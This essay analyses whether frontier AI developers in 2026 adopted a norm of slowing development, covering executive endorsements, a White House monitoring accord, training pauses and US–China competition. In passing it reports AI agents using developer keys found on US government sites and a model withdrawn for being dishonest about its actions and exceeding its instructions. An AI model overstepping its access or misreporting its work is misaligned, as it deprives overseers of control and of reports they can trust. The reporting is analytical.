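Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused the two companies in a post of "gambling with our lives". The post attracted more than 150 million views, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Jon Benton, who had left Anthropic shortly before, complained that AI companies were investing too little in safety. Resigning is a much greater sacrifice than signing a statement, which made these warnings harder to dismiss. That week OpenAI's Sam Altman told his staff that the company might slow its AI development, perhaps together with other labs, though he expected some to refuse.

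### Nine hours on 12 September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on the following Saturday. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the times of the replies:

| Time (US Eastern) | Who | Public position |
|---|---|---|
| 10 am | Amodei (Anthropic) | Developers must slow the rate at which they improve AI's capabilities |
| 11 am | Musk (xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI) | "Dario is right" |
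| 12.30 pm | Altman (OpenAI) | Agreed on the need to pace, and promised to admit independent evaluators |
| 7 pm | Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Called the direction correct but said the details needed work |

Amodei gave two reasons for writing. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which he urged every developer to treat as if it were its own. He proposed three steps, none of which would mean halting training: evaluators would work inside each company, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement.

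Altman went into more detail two days later, in a post that Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* describes. He argued that policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had focused on finished models, and that developers now needed rules for the training itself. OpenAI had begun writing a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expected to make a model significantly more capable. He accepted that this would slow progress, but thought the trade-off well worthwhile.

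Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also welcomed "deliberate pacing". Meta did not respond when TheWrap asked about the proposal. None of the four leaders said what rate of progress would be too fast or by what date they would slow down. But subscribers soon sued the four leaders' companies, alleging that they had agreed to slow down.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI. They agreed to four layers of control:

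1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any faults;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the other three layers.

The controls have to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that unintentionally get into other people's systems. The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop common standards. IANS, an Indian news agency, quotes a passage saying that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

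The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force and no penalties. It does not create a common auditor or specify how to test a model, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own evaluator and methods. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the event but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

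A government had now endorsed several of the expectations developers were forming about each other, and Meta had joined in. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, the developers had agreed to the part of his plan that lets outsiders see more, but not the part that would slow them down. Disclosure had also spread more easily than restraint in the safety frameworks.

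### What the companies gave up

OpenAI and Anthropic did take some expensive steps:

| When | Company | Step | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability |
| Late September | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work, after further incidents |
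| About a week later | OpenAI | Cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and exceeded its instructions |
| Announced in November | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment |
| Announced in November | Anthropic | Began a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | A first step towards a speed limit |

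OpenAI announced its September pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the agents found and used developer keys at the Department of Education, and reposted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. In both cases, the information was already public. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

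The cancelled release is harder to interpret, because a company can withhold a faulty product without following a norm. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes pressed on without asking for permission. Altman said the decision was a normal business one, since users would not have liked the model.

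Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic return the favour by releasing no new top-level models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its own or another rival caught up. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, after Google had started releasing its Gemini 4 models.

#### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Anthropic moved pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay, and Amodei said he would extend it if the safety work was not good enough by then. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei admits it will recover some of the lost time.

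The delay is short given how fast the work is moving. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At double speed, a company that stopped for six weeks of the year would still make as much progress in the other 46 as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old rate.

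The waiting period could matter more in the long run. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it stops each generation of AI from immediately speeding up the next. Suppose that each model helps to build its successor and that this takes *c* days. A wait of *w* days then reduces the pace to

*c*/(*c* + *w*)

of what it would otherwise be. If a new model takes 60 days, a 14-day wait leaves 81 per cent of the original pace. The wait has a larger effect as AI gets faster. If building a model took only 14 days, the same rule would halve the pace, and no company that followed it could produce more than 26 generations in a year.

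Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would limit developers to between four and six generations a year. The actual effect would be smaller than this calculation implies, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. Anthropic also exempts safety research from its rule, and Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself what qualifies.

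#### OpenAI's proposal and Google's releases

A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's, and a rule that developers show they have adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. As a first step, OpenAI decided to publish its perplexity scores, the measure of capability that Pachocki had suggested, although competitors could learn from them.

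Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI's September pause had come at "a real competitive cost", and that the company was making such decisions without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. But they still wouldn't know under their own proposal. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

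Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. It also reports that in September Logan Kilpatrick, a Google manager, said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Google has not announced a delay like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. This doesn't prove that Google ignored Hassabis's endorsement, since it could have trained these models before September, and Anthropic also kept releasing new ones. But a rival watching from outside would have seen no sign that Google had slowed down.

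### Washington and Beijing

Trump rejected a slowdown from the start. Asked about Amodei's essay that weekend, he said people were "bringing up things that won't happen". Later that month he met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and agreed to share information about AI's dangers. But he then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China and meant to stay there. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, argued that emergency legislation would make the United States lose the race to China.

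Amodei partly accepts this reasoning. He thinks democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects that had not slowed would otherwise overtake them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, he ranks possible agreements with China from easiest to hardest: a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; shared tests before release; a speed limit on recursive self-improvement; and a full pause.

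Some people in China would not welcome even the easier steps. Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a commentary published during the week of Coxon's resignation, urges Chinese companies not to be frightened by Silicon Valley's calls to slow AI. It argues that a country that is behind will never catch up if it slows down, and that international standards and audits write the leaders' position into law. It also calls Pachocki's essay contradictory for admitting that researchers are losing the ability to monitor AI and then proposing an automated AI researcher to help solve the problem. This is one commentary, not government policy, but it shows why a promise from American companies may not persuade their Chinese rivals.

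ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, questions whether Chinese developers would keep going at full speed if American ones slowed down. Chinese models trail American ones by about six or seven months. American labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is shorter largely because of what ChinaTalk calls drafting, after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Chinese companies can train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that have already worked and buy the same training material more cheaply a few months later.

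If American companies held each model back for another six months, their Chinese rivals would have to wait six more months to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the United States' lead, but probably not eliminate it. These estimates are uncertain because there is little evidence on how much Chinese companies gain from learning from American models. Of these measures, delaying releases does the most to protect the lead, but it does not stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one, which is the danger that worries Amodei most.

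China is a poor explanation for what happened among the American companies. Anthropic's six-week delay was about a fifth of a seven-month lead, well within the limit that Amodei describes. The United States as a whole gave up less than that, because Google kept releasing models that Chinese companies could learn from. In the autumn of 2026, a developer deciding whether to wait had more reason to worry about its rivals in California than about China.

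### Investors and the charge of self-interest

On the evening of 12 September, David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their appeal was a bid for regulatory capture, an attempt to get the rules written in their favour. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful labs in one country would be setting limits for everyone else. Smaller companies have a commercial interest in saying this, but they are right that rules can protect the companies that help write them.

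The timing also raised suspicion. Anthropic's public share offering in November was the largest on record, and an analyst told TheWrap that investors were paying partly for the company's reputation for safety. Tech Trenches found that Anthropic had already listed the training delay as a business risk in its 26 October prospectus. A month later, Amodei presented the same delay as an example of responsible conduct.

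Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on 30 November, the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the essay. OpenAI made a clearer sacrifice when Altman postponed its own share offering, saying the company had too much safety work to do.

Self-interest explains only some of the companies' behaviour. Coxon had nothing obvious to gain by resigning, and the law that Amodei wants would slow Anthropic as well as its rivals. People also do not need pure motives to follow a norm, and many do so to protect their reputations. Self-interest matters more for predicting what happens next, because if Anthropic is holding back partly to impress investors and recruits, it may stop once this no longer impresses them.

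### Public opinion

Berkowitz reported the day after the endorsements that by September data centres were unpopular, predictions of catastrophe had alarmed people, and legislators had begun to see political gains in cracking down.

Some of the pressure was bipartisan. In July, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would require AI companies to keep the ability to slow or shut down a catastrophically dangerous model, according to TheWrap. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September, introducing a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The leaders who endorsed pacing on September 12, less than two months before the midterm elections, may have hoped to head off a similar law. Pressure for new restrictions was still growing at the end of November, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI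 guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Public opinion is still a weak sanction on particular companies, though, because someone who thinks AI in general is moving too fast has no reason to prefer one developer to another. People have been more effective where they could object to something specific. In a Gallup survey cited in the Huxiu commentary, seven in ten Americans opposed having a data centre built near them, and according to the commentary, such opposition has led to several projects being cancelled.

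### Whether it was a cascade

The endorsements of 12 September look like a cascade. Four competitors took the same position in a day, and each of the last three referred to Amodei's essay. Altman had told his staff that OpenAI might slow down together with others, which suggests that he had a threshold above zero, meaning he would join only if others did.

But people also act together when they all respond to the same news. By the end of July, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had each publicly raised the possibility of a slowdown, and Musk had called for rivals to check each other's models. In September they needed to say the same thing at the same time more than they needed to change their minds. This is closer to Kuran's account of revolutions, in which people who have hidden their views discover that others share them, although these leaders had hardly hidden theirs. The day probably mainly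 changed what each leader believed about the others.

Actual slowdowns have not spread among developers in the same way. OpenAI's first pause came before Amodei's essay, and the reasons it gave for all three of its steps concerned its own agents and models. Anthropic did not make its delay depend on a rival holding back. Of the six or so leading developers, these two are the only ones known to have delayed anything important. Each of the others therefore sees two of its five rivals (40 per cent) holding back, while the developer in the earlier example needed to see at least three.

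In Bicchieri's terms, the leaders have gone some way towards a normative expectation by saying in public that every frontier developer ought to pace itself. The empirical expectation, that other developers will actually do so, is missing. Altman and Brockman come close to describing this gap when they complain that they cannot tell what other labs are doing.

#### The part that harm played

The Hugging Face incident was one of several causes. Amodei mentions it second, after the acceleration in AI research, and the employees who called for pacing in July did not mention it in their statement. The leaders reached their agreement 53 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and Astra's test results, Pachocki's essay and Coxon's resignation all came in between. If the incident alone had been enough, the agreement would probably have come sooner.

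Harm had a more direct effect on the company responsible for it. After its agents misbehaved, OpenAI changed its training, monitoring and release plans, at a noticeable cost to itself. Its rivals had suffered similar incidents but mostly responded with reviews and statements.

The dangers that moved people were also fairly sudden, such as a swarm of agents taking over the internet or a runaway increase in capability. Few of the new measures would detect people's gradual loss of influence over the economy and government, which Kulveit and colleagues describe. The accord's controls concern hacking and weapons, and evaluators examine one company at a time. OpenAI's proposal comes closest, because it would limit AI's abilities relative to people's even if every model behaved well, but OpenAI has not suggested where to set the limit.

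#### Whether anyone would punish a breach

A company that refused to let in any outside evaluator would now be breaking a promise that its leader signed beside the president, and journalists would certainly notice. The accord itself provides for no consequences, but the company might lose recruits or customers, and Congress might find it easier to pass a law.

A company that kept going at full speed would risk even less, because nobody has defined what pacing requires. The scientists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 published a list of experiments to postpone, so colleagues could tell exactly which experiments broke the pause. AI developers have no such list and no agreed maximum rate of progress. Amodei concluded in November that only a law could ensure widespread compliance. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to establish a standards body by early 2027,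 and that body could supply a definition before any such law passes. For now, Google's rivals might resent its four releases in about five weeks, but they cannot accuse it of breaking an agreed rule.
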